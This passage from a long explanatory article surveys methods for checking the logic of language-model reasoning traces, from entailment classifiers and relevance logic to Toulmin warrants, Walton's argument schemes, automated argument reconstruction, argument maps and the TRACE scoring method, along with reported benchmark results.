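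The mistakes often involved ignoring a condition. In one example, the premise states that an object is known to have a property "in the nilpotent case", and the hypothesis denies that the object is known to have it. Models labeled this a contradiction, but the hypothesis could be true outside the nilpotent case. Proofs often contain such conditions, and a classifier that ignores them will accept a proof that establishes a result for one case and then uses it for all cases.

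The models were also inconsistent. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but in 49 of 495 checks the verdict changed when the sentences were swapped. In 3 of 2,312 checks, a model failed to classify a sentence as entailing itself. In one of these, it described the sentences as identical but concluded that neither entailed the other.

Those accuracy figures are for models that newer ones have replaced. Small dedicated classifiers remain in use because they need little computing power, but they still perform poorly on mathematics. In September 2026, Jaulmes and Alam used their graphs to predict whether a trace had reached the right answer, and were correct 88% of the time for programming problems but 72% for competition mathematics. They attributed the gap to language models' difficulty with mathematical inference.

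### ROSCOE and ReCEval

In 2022 and 2023, researchers began to apply entailment classifiers to reasoning traces. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed 18 scores for a trace, covering qualities such as repetition and grammar as well as logic. The logic scores use only the classifier's probability of contradiction. One compares each step with every earlier step, finds the pair with the highest probability of contradiction, and subtracts that probability from 1. Another compares each step with the sentences of the question in the same way.

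This catches a trace that contradicts itself, but it treats neutral steps the same as entailed ones. The last step of the museum trace would get the full score, because nothing in the trace contradicts the claim that the visitor will have time.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) closed this gap in *ReCEval*. Their program splits each step into premises and a conclusion, joins the premises into one text, and scores the step by the classifier's probability that this text entails the conclusion, so a neutral step now scores low. A separate check tests whether the conclusion contradicts any earlier conclusion or any sentence of the question. The whole trace gets the score of its worst step.

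To compare the methods, Prasad and colleagues inserted errors into correct reasoning and measured how well each score separated the traces with errors from the correct ones, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect separation. When the inserted error was invented information, ReCEval reached 0.89 and the best ROSCOE score reached 0.62. Both methods did much worse on real errors, which human annotators had marked in models' solutions to school mathematics problems. For logical errors in these solutions, ReCEval scored 0.25 and ROSCOE 0.22.

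Part of the difficulty was finding the premises. When the researchers supplied the correct division into premises and conclusion, the entailment score for invented information rose from 0.71 to 0.89 on their development data. ReCEval's entailment check takes premises only from the step itself. The step "So the visitor will have time to see the whole collection" contains none, because its premises are in earlier lines.

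### Conclusions that need two premises

A tester could try to fix this by comparing the conclusion with each earlier sentence in turn. Consider an invented example:

- Last entry to the museum is at 16:00.
- The next bus reaches the museum at 16:20.
- So passengers on the next bus cannot visit the museum today.

The time of last entry doesn't entail the conclusion by itself, because the bus might arrive at noon, and neither does the bus time, because the museum might be open all evening. A classifier that compares sentences in pairs should therefore label both pairs "neutral", and there is no way to combine the two low scores to detect that the premises together entail the conclusion.

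Contradictions can go unnoticed in the same way. If the conclusion were instead "Passengers on the next bus went in as soon as they arrived", any two of the three sentences could be true together, but all three could not. The pairwise contradiction checks in ROSCOE and ReCEval would miss this.

The remedy is to give the classifier all the premises at once. You et al. compared the approaches on DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with labeled errors. With GPT-4o-mini judging entailment, checking each claim against everything before it scored 0.70 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the ROSCOE and ReCEval checks scored between 0.42 and 0.57. With Qwen3-4B, the advantage disappeared (0.51, against 0.53 for one of the ReCEval checks), so joining the premises only helps if the model can use them.

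Training and testing such a classifier requires examples with several premises, and most of the older datasets have only one. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, built a dataset called EntailmentBank to supply them. Trained annotators took 1,840 school science questions and showed how each answer follows from simple facts, by way of intermediate conclusions. The resulting trees contain 5,881 steps, most of which combine two facts. One step, in simplified wording, runs:

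- Compounds consist of at least two elements joined by chemical bonds.
- Sodium chloride consists of two elements joined in this way.
- So sodium chloride is a compound.

Neither fact alone is enough to support the conclusion, and the tree records which facts are needed. Researchers can cut the trees into single steps and use each as a test item, as *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) does.

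EntailmentBank, however, uses the looser standard, since its annotators asked what a person would typically infer. One of their steps goes from "if two species have similar characteristics, they may share a common ancestor" to a conclusion about rhinoceroses and horses that keeps the uncertainty with the word "might". Other steps are less strict, such as the sodium chloride one, which is strictly valid only if its first line is a definition, so that everything made this way counts as a compound. The annotators also aimed to write down everything a young child would need to know, and traces are rarely so explicit.

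### The objection from relevance

Even a program that applied strict entailment perfectly would accept some absurd inferences. A theorem of arithmetic can't be false, so it follows from any premises, and "The museum closes at 17:00, so there are infinitely many prime numbers" counts as valid.

Contradictory premises cause a similar problem. They can't all be true, so there is no situation where they are true and the conclusion is false, whatever the conclusion is. Logicians can also derive any conclusion from them step by step. Suppose a trace contains both "The bus runs today" and "The bus does not run today". The first implies that either the bus runs today or the museum is free. But the bus does not run today, so the museum is free.

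A tester would run into both problems. In mathematics, any theorem would pass, even if the tester allowed no background knowledge. If a trace contradicted itself on its first page and the tester used all the earlier text as premises, every later step would pass.

Defenders of the standard definition reply that such inferences are valid but useless, and that they violate norms of good conversation, not of logic. Relevance logicians disagree. Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap, who developed the best-known relevance logics, held that premises entail a conclusion only if they are relevant to it. In their systems, "if A then B" can be a logical truth only if A and B share a basic statement, and a proof of B from A must use A. The inference from closing time to prime numbers fails both conditions.

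Relevance logicians block the argument about the free museum by rejecting its last step, from "A or B" and "not A" to B. The only support in the trace for "either the bus runs or the museum is free" is that the bus runs, so the statement gives no reason to think the museum is free if the bus doesn't run. One objection is that people use this form of argument constantly, for example to work out which of two suspects is guilty. Relevance logicians reply that in ordinary cases "or" expresses a real connection (if it wasn't one suspect, it was the other), and that the argument is then acceptable.

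A tester doesn't have to choose between these logics. The word "so" presents the premises as support for the conclusion, and on either view the closing time doesn't support a claim about primes. The tester can still require that the premises be used, and can check this by replacing a link's stated premises with an unrelated true sentence and scoring the link again. If the entailment score stays high, the stated premises made no difference to it.

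De Paiva and colleagues used the same check to detect guessing. One of their hypotheses is a theorem of category theory, so it strictly follows from any premise, including "Right adjoints preserve limits". They nevertheless counted "neutral" as the correct answer for every pair. The looser standard already requires relevance, because a typical reader wouldn't infer a theorem from an unrelated sentence.

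To guard against contradictions, the tester should supply only the premises that the link relies on and check that they are consistent before scoring the link. A contradiction elsewhere in the trace then can't make the link pass.

The replacement check can also raise false alarms. If a conclusion has two sufficient reasons, removing one of them leaves the score high, so the tester has to remove both. Familiar conclusions cause more trouble. "42 is 6 times 7, so 42 is even" is a good inference, but a model that has already learned that 42 is even may give the conclusion a high score whatever the premise is. It helps to rewrite the link without the familiar number, as in "*n* is 6 times a whole number, so *n* is even", because the model can't have memorized that *n* is even.

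Replacing the city's name with an invented one also exposes the flaw in the Canberra inference. Few people would accept "Velm has a parliament building, so Velm is the capital." The method doesn't work for inferences that depend on facts about the thing named. "The capital of Australia is on the coast" does follow from "Sydney is the capital of Australia", but the inference can't be judged with Velm in place of Sydney because nobody knows whether Velm is on the coast.

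## Unstated premises and support short of entailment

The inference about Sydney depends on the unstated premise that Sydney is a coastal city. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Enthymemes are common because writers rarely state what their readers already know. A tester can add the missing premise and check the completed argument, but has to decide which premises to add and when to stop adding them.

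### Carroll's regress

Nobody can write in everything, as Lewis Carroll showed in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). In this short dialogue, Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a step from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept that too, and writes it down as premise C. The tortoise agrees, then points out that the step from A, B and C to Z depends on another rule, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D. Months later he has nearly filled his notebook, and the tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

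Carroll doesn't state a moral, but the usual one is that adding a rule to the premises can't replace using it, because someone still has to infer the conclusion from the longer list of premises. The philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer means learning to do something, not just learning which claims follow from which. So a tester shouldn't fail a link merely because the trace doesn't state the rule behind it, since every link would fail by that standard, even in a flawless proof.

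The regress leaves open which rules a tester should allow without a premise. A tester could allow only a few rules of formal logic, such as the rule that "A" and "if A then B" give "B", and require everything else to be stated as a premise.

### Warrants and material inference

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin distinguished rules from premises. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so, presumably, he is a British subject. This step relies on the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, which Toulmin called the warrant. The nationality laws of the time back the warrant, and "presumably" allows for exceptions, such as a child of two foreign parents.

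One reason to separate premises from warrants is that doubts about them call for different evidence. Harry's birth certificate settles a doubt about the premise, but settling a doubt about the warrant requires citing the law. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) reports an objection that the distinction is clear only in Toulmin's own examples, and that premises and warrants are hard to tell apart in practice. A tester can check both the birthplace and the law without resolving this dispute.

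Philosophers disagree about whether inferences like "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" depend on an unstated premise. On the traditional view, this is a valid argument with a premise left out, such as "When it rains, the streets get wet." Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1953 that such an inference can be good as it stands, because of the content of "rain", "street" and "wet" and not because of its logical form. Robert Brandom developed this idea of material inference, using examples such as the inference from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" to "Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh". On this account, being ready to make that inference is part of understanding "west" and "east", and an "if" sentence only states a rule that the speaker was already following.

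The traditional view can stop Carroll's regress with formal rules, so the regress doesn't decide the matter. It also has a practical advantage, because a written premise is easier to question than a habit. But the premise about rain is hard to state correctly. "Whenever it rains, the streets get wet" is false, because some streets have roofs. Adding "unless something keeps the rain off" accounts for roofs, but the road might be heated or the rain might evaporate before it lands, and nobody can list every exception in advance. "Unless the streets stay dry for some reason" covers every exception but makes the premise empty. Sellars and Brandom avoid this difficulty by not requiring a strict rule.

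When testing a trace, it makes sense to require a stated premise only where an informed reader might doubt it. Few readers would ask for one about rain and streets, but many would want one about how long the museum's collection takes to see.

### The trivialization argument

One tempting test is to add the missing premise and see whether the result is valid. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, discuss a well-known objection to this, for which they cite the philosophers Trudy Govier and David Hitchcock. It goes like this:

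1. For any premises and any conclusion, someone can write the sentence "If these premises are true, so is the conclusion."
2. The premises and this sentence together entail the conclusion.
3. So adding the sentence makes any link valid, however bad it was.
4. A test that every link can pass doesn't separate good links from bad ones.
5. So making a link valid by adding a premise doesn't show that the link was justified.

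The Canberra line passes easily, because adding the premise "If Canberra has a parliament building, Canberra is the capital" makes the argument valid. Read as a material conditional, the added premise is also true, so the repaired argument is sound.

Recent experiments are consistent with the objection. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared programs that rewrite arguments as premises and a conclusion. Two of the programs always produced valid results, but when a judge model compared how accurately the two represented the original text, the older program won only 21.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) had a language model write three steps from a premise to a claim. A program that checks logical formulas then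 found entailment in 56.0% of arguments from online debates, up from 27.6% with nothing added. The model had instructions to end at the claim, so the increase doesn't show that the original reasons were good.

The natural reply is to let a tester add only premises that are independently acceptable, general, and no stronger than the argument needs. Each condition helps but is more complicated than it sounds.

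A premise is independently acceptable if there is reason to believe it without already believing the conclusion. The "if" sentence added to the Canberra line fails this test, because the only reason to believe it is that Canberra is the capital. But asking whether anyone has independent reason to believe "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" amounts to asking whether the premises support the conclusion, so checking for validity does not help answer the question.

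A tester can check a general premise against known cases. For example, "Any city with a parliament building is its country's capital" is false because Sydney has a parliament building but isn't Australia's capital. Pastor and Oostdijk discuss a tweet about a woman who caught the illness she was vaccinated against, from which the writer concludes that the vaccine isn't a classic vaccine. The formula they add links only those two claims, so a tester has to decide whether this is a classic vaccine before checking it. Their English version of the same premise covers anyone who gets sick in this way. A tester can check that version, and it is false because even the measles vaccine fails to protect some people.

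A premise can be general in form and still cover only a single case, as in "Any city with a parliament building and a name starting with 'Canb' is its country's capital." It can also be too general. Ryu and colleagues give the example of a program that turns "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" into a claim about all medicines. The writer's argument never needed that claim, so refuting it wouldn't show anything about the argument.

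Requiring the weakest sufficient premise should prevent this, but if taken literally it brings back the original problem. Let P be the stated premises, C the conclusion and X any added premise that makes the argument valid. Whenever X is true, either P is false or C is true, which is exactly when P → C is true. Every such X therefore entails P → C, so the weakest premise that works is P → C, the trivial one. The requirement is only useful for choosing among premises that are already general and independently supported.

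The reply works reasonably well with that order of priority. For the museum, a good candidate is "Visitors can see the whole collection in 75 minutes." It applies to all visitors, it doesn't go much beyond what the argument needs, and the museum's staff could confirm it. Nothing in the trace supports it, so the link fails, but the tester now knows which fact would repair it.

Often more than one unstated premise could support an inference. *A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale* (2021) collected 6,000 warrants for 600 arguments. Language models can also supply candidates, and Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024), in *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, prompt them to do so by naming Toulmin's model. A tester who finds one candidate false should try others before judging the inference unjustified, because the writer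 may not have relied on the false one.

People find this work hard. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators read 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.516. While the researchers were developing the guidelines, agreement among three annotators began at 0.018. It reached 0.454 in the third batch, after the researchers had required annotators to write out premises and conclusions and narrowed the range of topics, then fell to 0.310 in the fourth, where one annotator's work was erratic. The stricter instructions probably helped, but practice may have helped too.

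### Evidence that falls short of proof

Many good inferences can't be made valid by adding a premise that a careful person would accept. The table gives invented examples of four common kinds, each with new information that would undermine the inference.

| Kind of support | Example | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, from observed cases to others | The bus was on time every day last month, so it will be on time today. | A tree has blocked the road. |
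| Abduction, to the best explanation | The museum's parking lot is empty at noon, so the museum is closed today. | Workers are resurfacing the parking lot. |
| Analogy, from one case to a similar one | The museum in the next town is the same size and takes an hour, so this one takes an hour. | This one includes a two-hour film. |
| Testimony, from what someone reports | The ticket clerk says the collection takes an hour, so it does. | The clerk started work this morning. |

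Support short of entailment is defeasible, so new information can defeat it even though the original premises are still true. A valid argument can't lose its validity this way, because premises that entail a conclusion still entail it when more premises are added.

Philosophers often describe such support in terms of probability. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if it makes H more probable:

P(H given E) > P(H)

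Here P(H) is the probability of H before taking E into account. E can confirm H in this sense without proving it. Suppose someone picks one of Australia's 100 largest cities and towns at random. The probability that it is the national capital is 1 in 100. If the place has a parliament building, only eight candidates remain (Canberra, the six state capitals and Darwin), so the probability rises to 1 in 8.

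So having a parliament building raises the probability that a city is the capital. The Canberra inference is still unjustified, because "so" presents the conclusion as established when it is probably false even given that evidence.

A conclusion can be almost certain without being supported by the stated premises. In "The museum closes at 17:00, so this lottery ticket will lose", the ticket will almost certainly lose, but the closing time doesn't make that any more likely. A tester therefore has to check whether the premises raise the probability of the conclusion, and whether they raise it enough to justify how confidently the conclusion is worded.

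But most steps in a trace don't come with probabilities. The Australian example works because someone can count the cities. The result also depends on the background knowledge used in the calculation, which has to leave the conclusion open. If a reader is already certain that Canberra is the capital, P(H) is 1 and no evidence can raise it. Rough numbers can still show how a good link stops being good.

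One inference in the house example is "The lights are off, so they have left." Suppose the family is out on 50 evenings in 100, and the house is dark on 45 of those 50 evenings and on 15 of the 50 when they are home. The house is then dark on 60 evenings, and they are out on 45 of these, so seeing it dark raises the probability that they have left from 0.5 to 0.75. If a neighbor then hears that the whole street has lost power, the probability returns to 0.5, because the house would be dark whether or not anyone was home. If the family turns out to have a battery that keeps their lights on during power cuts, the darkness is evidence again.

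The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeat, undercutting and rebutting. The power cut undercuts the inference because the house would be dark even if the family were home, but it isn't evidence that they are. Seeing one of them at the window would be evidence that they are home, so it would rebut the conclusion. A search for contradictions might catch the sighting but would miss the power cut, which is consistent with everything the neighbor believes.

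Models that do well on entailment don't necessarily do well on abduction. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) introduced the task of choosing the better of two explanations. In one item that Feng and Hunter reproduce, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning reading over coffee, and the better explanation is that none of Jane's students had a lesson that day. Even after training on this task, a type of model that scored 88.9% on entailment scored only 58.8% (guessing gives 50%). The gap exaggerates the difference between the two skills, because the researchers filtered the task's data to make it hard for models. The filtering alone lowered the score of BERT, a stronger model, by about 20 points.

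### Argument schemes and critical questions

Douglas Walton's work offers a way to test defeasible links without numbers. Walton and colleagues catalogued about 60 argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning, each with a list of critical questions. In the scheme called argument from position to know, a source is in a position to know about some subject and asserts a claim about it, so the claim is plausibly true. Applied to the ticket clerk, the critical questions are:

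- Is the clerk in a position to know how long visitors take?
- Is the clerk honest and reliable?
- Did the clerk really say that it takes an hour?

The last question is especially useful for reasoning traces, since language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't contain the claim. For expert opinion, Walton also asks whether the claim lies within the expert's field, whether other experts agree and what evidence the expert has. The main question about an analogy is whether the two cases differ in a way that matters.

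Schemes also limit which premises a tester may add. Pastor and Oostdijk use them for this, and treat entailment only as a check that nothing is missing. In one tweet they discuss, the writer cites Deborah Birx, a former White House coronavirus coordinator, to conclude that nobody had proved a vaccine would prevent infection. The scheme supplies the missing premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, which gives a tester much more to investigate than a bare "if Birx says so, it is true."

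However, fitting a scheme doesn't show that an argument is good. Pastor and Oostdijk fit fallacies into schemes too, because they aim to recover what a writer assumed, not to grade it. The answers to the critical questions separate good arguments from bad ones, but Walton's lists include no rule for how many answers are enough. A questioner could keep asking indefinitely, like Carroll's tortoise. Gordon, Prakken and Walton responded in 2007 by dividing the questions into two groups. Some put the burden on the arguer as soon as anyone asks them, while others count only if the questioner has evidence. With this approach, a tester could require evidence before treating the clerk's honesty as an issue.

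Testers can also choose the wrong scheme. Habernal and colleagues note that even Walton has had difficulty matching schemes to real arguments. A tester who chooses the wrong scheme will ask the wrong questions. For example, one who treats the clerk's report as an analogy might never ask how long the clerk has worked there.

### Can models pick the right warrant?

Habernal and colleagues built a test of whether a model can recognize the assumption, or warrant, behind an argument. They took the arguments from readers' comments on debates in the *New York Times*. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defense. Crowd workers first wrote an assumption under which the same reason would support the opposite claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed it as little as possible so that it supported the original claim,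 giving "most house cats face enemies". The model sees the reason, the claim and both assumptions, and has to choose the assumption under which the reason supports the claim.

Writing warrants this way is useful in itself because it isolates the fact in dispute. For the museum trace, the two warrants would be that the collection takes less than 75 minutes to see and that it takes more.

The correct answer in this task doesn't have to be true. One commenter argued that marijuana isn't a gateway drug, because milk isn't one even though most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana", which Habernal and colleagues themselves call a false analogy. A model could therefore get every item right without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

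The finished dataset had 1,970 items. The 173 people surveyed averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The researchers' best model scored 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, got 77% from BERT in its best run, almost as good as an untrained person. They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the reason and claim that a warrant has to connect, and it still reached 71%. The strongest cue was the word "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and in those items choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time, probably because many workers wrote the correct warrant by adding "not" to the other one.

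Niven and Kao added a mirror image of every item to cancel such cues. In one original item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The mirrored item has the opposite claim, so its correct warrant is that all other search engines do redirect to Google. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so a model that looks only at the warrants can't beat 50%. On the new test items, BERT averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%.

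Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is fair for the models they tested, but those models were trained on the original items, which contained the cues, so the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data. Other systems had the same problem. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, reran six systems from a 2018 competition on the balanced items. The systems scored between 46.6% and 55.5%, and the competition's winner fell from 71.4% to 50.0%.

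Scores have since risen substantially. Ryu and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the task and got between 87% and 93%. They cite the original dataset, and if they used it without the mirrored items, cue words could explain part of those scores. They also tested two small models with no special training on the task, which scored 70% and 72%. These results may be more informative because the models had less opportunity to learn that "not" tends to mark the right answer, unless the dataset was in their general training data.

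*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes warrant choice in a group of five reasoning tasks, along with identifying schemes and fallacies. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.47 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Several other models also did worse with this prompt. The researchers traced many of the errors to emotional language in the arguments and to models not following the instructions.

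## Argument maps and reconstructed arguments

Walton's critical questions deal with one inference at a time, but most conclusions rest on several. An argument map is a diagram that shows how these inferences fit together, with claims as nodes and the relations between them as arrows. Textbooks on argumentation have long taught students to draw such maps by hand. Programs can now draw them from ordinary text, including a language model's reasoning, and some also fill in unstated premises.

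### How to draw a map

A mapmaker starts with the conclusion, places each claim that directly supports it underneath with an arrow pointing up, and then looks for support for each of those claims in turn. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a language model works in the same order. The program doesn't let the arrows form a loop, because a premise that depends on its own conclusion can't give that conclusion independent support.

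Some premises support a conclusion only when combined. In the example about the late bus, the time of last entry and the bus's arrival time are both needed to show that its passengers can't visit the museum today. Textbooks call such premises linked, and maps show them joined, with a single arrow to the conclusion. If the museum's website also says it is closed all day, that is a separate reason with its own arrow. Textbooks call separate reasons convergent. A tester needs to know which kind a premise is, because refuting a linked premise makes the inference fail, while a convergent reason can still support the conclusion after the other is refuted.

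Objections get arrows too, usually in another color. In an example from Pirozelli and colleagues, someone sees that the lawn is wet and concludes that it rained. The objection "The lawn isn't wet" contradicts the premise. "The sprinkler ran overnight" is consistent with the premise but undercuts the inference, so its arrow should end on the arrow between the two claims, not on either claim.

A map can also show what a writer left out. Another of their examples is an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail will drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The map adds two unstated premises: that the board will act to prevent failures, and that the teacher has to do what the board wants. Someone who knows that the board has no power over grades can point to the premise that is wrong.

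### Checking the terms

One way to find missing premises is to check that every important term in the conclusion appears in at least one premise. Some teachers of argument mapping call this the rabbit rule, because nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat that doesn't contain one. Here is an invented argument that breaks it:

- This bread contains rye.
- So Tom can't eat this bread.

The premise doesn't mention Tom or eating. Adding "Tom can't eat anything that contains gluten" fixes that, but "rye" and "gluten" now appear only once each, and nothing connects them. Under a companion rule, a term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion should also appear in another premise. Adding "Anything that contains rye contains gluten" satisfies this rule, and the three premises together entail the conclusion. A tester now has two specific claims to check, one about Tom and one about rye.

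The same check flags "capital" in the Canberra line and "collection" in the last step of the museum trace, but it misses invalid arguments that have the right terms in the wrong arrangement. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, someone reasons that if it's snowing then it's cold, and it is cold, so it's snowing. Both terms are present, but it can be cold without snow. The check also raises false alarms. It would flag "Today is Monday, so it is Monday or Tuesday", which is valid even though "Tuesday" is new. The trivial premise "If this bread contains rye, Tom can't eat this bread" would have satisfied both rules.

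### Two reconstruction engines

Besides comparing terms, a program can translate the premises and conclusion into logic and test whether the premises entail the conclusion. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built such a program, AAR, to find where peer reviewers of AI research base a criticism on a mistake about the paper. Annotators often disagreed about whether a criticism was correct, because a single criticism can combine true and false premises, some of them unstated. AAR writes out all the premises so that annotators can judge each one separately.

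Fifteen graduate students annotated reviews of 40 papers and found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were false or had a false premise. Eight language models agreed only moderately with the students (chance-corrected agreement was 0.3–0.4), but they agreed more when they judged premises one by one than when they judged the whole criticism. This is a good practical reason to reconstruct an argument, even if the reconstructed argument isn't valid.

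In 2026, Ryu and colleagues extended AAR to arguments of every kind. Their new engine, GAAR, works in six stages:

1. A language model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. The model writes out the conclusion and the premises, including unstated ones.
3. The model translates them into logical formulas.
4. A solver, a program that can decide whether one formula follows from others, tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, the engine goes back to stage 2. If they do, it deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion needs.
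5. The model translates the remaining formulas back into English, which makes their exact content visible.
6. A judge model compares the result with the original text. It checks for accuracy (the premises mean what the writer meant), completeness (no essential premise is missing) and parsimony (no premise is unnecessary). If the result fails on any of these, the engine goes back to stage 2 with the judge's comments.

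Ryu and colleagues trace an example through these stages in which a writer argues that a society that allows contraception should also allow abortion, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The model flagged a possible false equivalence and wrote six premises. One was a general rule that if two practices both have this effect and one is allowed, the other should be too. The argument passed the solver, and the engine deleted a premise about the morning-after pill because the proof didn't need it. The judge then marked the rule as too general because it would also cover abstinence, which the writer didn't have in mind. In the second round, the model wrote premises about only contraception and abortion, and the judge accepted them.

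The second version is closer to the original text but harder to test. A reader can test the general rule on forced sterilization, which also prevents potential human beings from developing and which few people would allow, but the narrower premises apply to no other practice. This wasn't an isolated case, because the judge's instructions recommend replacing a rule that goes beyond the writer's intent with an "if" sentence about the particular case.

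For arguments that aren't deductive, GAAR adds the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which is the premise at issue in the trivialization argument. In one case, the researchers had a model insert an appeal to authority into an argument against compulsory vaccination. The reconstruction includes the premise that if a certain official says people can't be forced into medical procedures, the policy should be rejected. This makes the argument valid by turning the fallacy into a premise, which a reader can at least see and reject.

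### What the 100% figure means

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments, mostly from debates, to build a dataset called Arguinas. The arguments average 269 words and about eight premises. GPT-5.2 classified roughly 41% of the premises as unstated. The share was 36–38% in arguments that language models wrote for the dataset and 42–52% in those from debate handbooks, a debate website and the *New York Times*. The dataset contains no reasoning traces, but if traces resemble its model-written arguments, a tester would have to supply more than a third of the premises.

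The researchers also asked six model setups to reconstruct arguments directly, without an engine. Between 39% and 81% of these reconstructions were valid, compared with 100% for GAAR. The 100% is partly built in, because the engine keeps sending an argument back until the solver accepts it, and arguments with formal fallacies skip the solver. The model was also told to add any formula missing from the proof when checking validity in GAAR, but to add nothing when checking the direct reconstructions. The 100% is therefore mostly a result of the procedure, and is little evidence of how good the original arguments were.

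Validity can even come at the cost of accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Arguinas wrote valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time without a solver's help, while a general-purpose model of the same size managed 25.8%. But when a judge model compared how well the two represented the original arguments, the general-purpose model won 64.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. (In a sample of 120 such comparisons between other systems, a human expert agreed with the judge 89.2% of the time.)

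Forcing arguments into a valid form causes the most trouble with inductive ones. AAR recast 80.6% of inductive arguments as deductive, according to an automatic evaluation by GPT-5.2. GAAR keeps the observations as separate premises and puts the inductive step into an "if" sentence, so a reader can at least see the step, but not how strongly the observations support the conclusion. For the earlier inference about the punctual bus, GAAR's template would give a premise like "If the bus was on time every day last month, it will be on time today". That premise is too strong to accept, but a tester who failed every argument with such a premise would fail most good inductive reasoning.

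### Maps made from a model's reasoning

The philosopher Gregor Betz, who worked on both engines, had earlier built Logikon, a system that maps a model's reasoning before the model answers. *Guided Reasoning* (Betz, 2024) describes the process. One model generates reasons for and against each possible answer. A second model, the guide, extracts the claims and rates how relevant each is to every other. The program keeps the strongest connections as arrows in the map. The guide then prompts the first model to judge how plausible each claim is, starting at the outer ends of the map and working toward the center. Claims that the first model judges implausible are dropped, and each later judgment takes into account only the remaining reasons.

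Betz's own example shows how this can go wrong. Bob wants a reliable, cheap car and is deciding whether to buy a Mercedes. The map lists "Mercedes cars are expensive" among the reasons *for* buying one. It also gives Bob's plan to sell the car later as a reason to consider a Toyota. The models were small or are now old, so current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the program draws an arrow when a model rates two claims as relevant to each other, and a relevant claim can be a bad reason, or a reason for the opposite conclusion.

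Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) developed *Glassbox*, a newer system that shows a map beside each chat answer. It can draw four kinds of map: one with logical rules, one with probabilities, one with Toulmin's categories, and one in which every claim has a confidence value that arguments for and against it raise or lower. Several judge models vote on each map, and if a majority rejects it, the model that wrote it tries again. At the medium setting there are three judges and at most two repairs, after which the user sees the map even if it has failed.

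In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper. Two judges reject the first map because neither of its supporting reasons has an arrow to the conclusion. The repaired map rates "accept" at 40%. The researcher then raises the confidence that they have enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, and the rating rises to 52%. This makes it easy to see how much the answer depends on one claim. However, the calculation uses only the numbers and the arrows, so an irrelevant claim in the same place with the same confidence would have had the same effect. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), who built a similar tool called *GroundWork* for arguments based on documents, note that an arrow records a relation but doesn't by itself justify the claim it points to.

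Reasoning in argument maps doesn't seem to make answers much worse. Nowak and colleagues compared it with ordinary chain of thought using two models and three sets of questions. The largest drop was from 84.6% to 79.5%, and the largest gain was from 25.6% to 28.6%. They have not yet checked the judges' verdicts against human ones.

### TRACE: good links or the right parts?

Kim and Yang (2026) took a different approach in *TRACE*, which scores a trace without drawing a map or looking at the answer. A small classifier labels each sentence with one or more of eight roles. Six are Toulmin's: claim, evidence, warrant, backing (support for a warrant), qualifier and rebuttal. The other two are monitoring, as in "Wait, I need to be more careful", and evaluation. The score combines two numbers between 0 and 1:

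TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V measures how closely the sentences' labels match a list of approved labels and combinations, such as "claim" or "evidence and warrant". C depends on the order of the labels:

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

Kim and Yang count going from evidence to a claim as a good transition and going from one monitoring sentence to another as a bad one, which they take as a sign that the reasoning has stalled.

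The average TRACE scores of seven models on 39 benchmarks, computed from about 26,000 traces, had a correlation of 0.74 with the models' accuracy (1 would be perfect). Trace length correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.15). TRACE also helped in training. A small model rewarded for correct answers and for length reached 77.9% on school mathematics problems, and 84.7% when TRACE was added to the rewards.

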